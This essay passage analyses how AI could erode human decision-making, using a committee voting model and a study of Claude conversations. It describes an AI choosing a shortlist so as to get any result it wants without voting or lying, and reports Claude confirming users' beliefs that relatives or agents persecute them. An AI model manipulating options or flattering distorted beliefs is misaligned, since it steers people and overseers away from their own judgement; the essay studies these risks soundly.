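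The model measures agency by how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can change these:

- human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions
- AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the group that decides
- agenda control, in which AI influences the options that people get to choose from.

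Suppose Kim, Lee and Mia sit on a committee at the insurance regulator that decides by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a question, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions, all made up of people. The table shows what happens if two members lose their votes, if two AIs gain votes, or if an AI chooses the two options the committee votes on.

| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions made up only of people |
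|---|---|---|---|
| Three people vote | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Only one person votes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three people and two AIs vote | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Three people vote on an AI's shortlist | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When two AIs join three people in a vote, the people still have a majority, but they can be sure of winning without an AI's help only if all three agree. When an AI draws up the shortlist instead, people cast every vote but can't be sure of getting any option without the AI's help, because it can leave out the one they want. Counting only the voters would miss this second loss of influence.

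Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The second row fits this description too, so the model can be used to detect power concentrating in one person as well as power passing to AI. But the number of coalitions is not enough by itself to show a loss of human control, because a jury that has to be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, containing all twelve jurors.

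### How a shortlist can settle a vote

An AI that chooses the shortlist can sometimes do more than block an option. Suppose the committee is choosing a rule for rejected insurance claims. A person could review every rejection, customers could have a right of appeal to a person, or the regulator could fine insurers for wrongful rejections. The members rank the three rules like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
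|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Review | Appeal | Fines |
| Lee | Appeal | Fines | Review |
| Mia | Fines | Review | Appeal |

If the AI offers a choice between review and appeal, Kim and Mia vote for review, and it wins. If it offers appeal and fines, Kim and Lee choose appeal. If it offers fines and review, Lee and Mia choose fines. The AI can get any of the three results without voting or lying. Each time, two of the three members prefer the winner to the other option, so they have little reason to complain.

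The trick depends on the members disagreeing in this way. If they all put review first, it would win on any shortlist that included it. But an AI that chose each new proposal during the voting could have even more power. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues study an agenda setter who has no vote and faces a legislature that decides by majority. A setter who can control the agenda in real time has what they call "dictatorial power" if the voters' preferences can be manipulated. The setter need not be an AI, and human committee chairs have long used the same methods.

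Kim, Lee and Mia would notice a missing rule if there were only three possible rules, but probably not if an AI had cut 200 down to two. An auditor could check for missing options by having people draw up their own shortlist, without AI, for each decision in a random sample and comparing it with the AI's. That would cost money, but it would catch omissions that a count of votes misses.

The model would be much harder to apply to a whole economy than to a committee. Nobody publishes a list of who could stop an insurer from automating its claims department, and a formal right to vote may mean little to someone who depends on AI for every fact. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether organisations could go back to human decisions. The insurer could switch off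 its AI for a day each year. If it settled fewer claims each time, its directors would know that they were losing the ability to go back, whether or not they wanted to.

### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Some of the best data so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

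Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first even though they care about wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

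A transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Severe forms were rare, and the most common, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, for example by confirming that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

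About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

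The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, especially from about June, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, since the share also grew within those subjects. New models may have contributed, and so may changes in which users left ratings or how willing they were to discuss their problems.

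Users gave these potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Their ratings were much lower when they seemed to have acted against their values, but not when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Anthropic concludes that people tend to like such exchanges at the time. User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning sign, and training AI to please users might make the problem worse. In a separate test on 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers did little to encourage or discourage disempowering ones.

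The percentages are rough. The AI classifier's ratings were within one level of the human judges' ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. An error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one, which would count towards the trend. The study also covers only one company's assistant and analyses each conversation separately.

More importantly, the study does not measure influence over society. A former claims handler could understand the world perfectly, act on their own values and still have no effect on the economy or the government. The study is most useful as evidence that people can lose some control over their own decisions without minding, so complaints are less likely to give an early warning of larger losses.

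### Would anyone act on a warning?

Measuring a loss of human influence does not stop it. An insurer that learns its staff are losing influence, for example, still has to compete with automated rivals. Sahoo expects governments to keep focusing on visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, while people's role in the economy shrinks slowly and gets little attention.

Voters react to losses they can feel. The Hindustan Times article says that pay rising more slowly than prices helped the Democrats win the 2026 midterm elections. It also quotes Jason Draho, an investment strategist at UBS, who expects that if workers' share keeps falling sharply, "politics start to push back". This is evidence that statistics can matter, but mainly when people are getting poorer. In relative disempowerment, their incomes may rise every year, and they may not care about a chart showing that their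 share is falling.

The best answer to the objection is to agree in advance on a threshold and on what happens when an indicator crosses it. Agreement may be easier before people know who will lose, and once the rule is in place, anyone who wants to prevent the response has to get the rule changed. The United States already does this with unemployment benefits. Under a 1970 law, states pay up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment among insured workers reaches 5 per cent and is well above its recent average. A contract that paid insurance staff in shares as their jobs were automated would work the same way.

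Powerful parties can still ignore a threshold. In 2003 France and Germany exceeded the European Union's limit on budget deficits, and finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines. More recently, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A threshold is more likely to hold if it is crossed while the people it protects can still strike, sue or vote out the government. If it is crossed only once the evidence is beyond doubt, they may have no way to enforce it.

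Companies would also try to satisfy the rule with as little effort as possible. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in decisions about democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. If the rule counted only human voters, the committee that votes on an AI's shortlist would fully comply. The rule would also have to cover who chooses the options, and the reviewers would need enough time and information to say no.

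Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that there were no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, which makes it hard to agree on a threshold. The EU has adopted a rule that two people must confirm a remote identification, but this minimum for human participation covers only that kind of decision. Anthropic's economic framework, which ties its larger measures to unemployment, comes closer to a trigger for society as a whole. However, it binds no government, and unemployment figures would not count the loss of influence among people who keep their jobs but only approve what an AI has decided.
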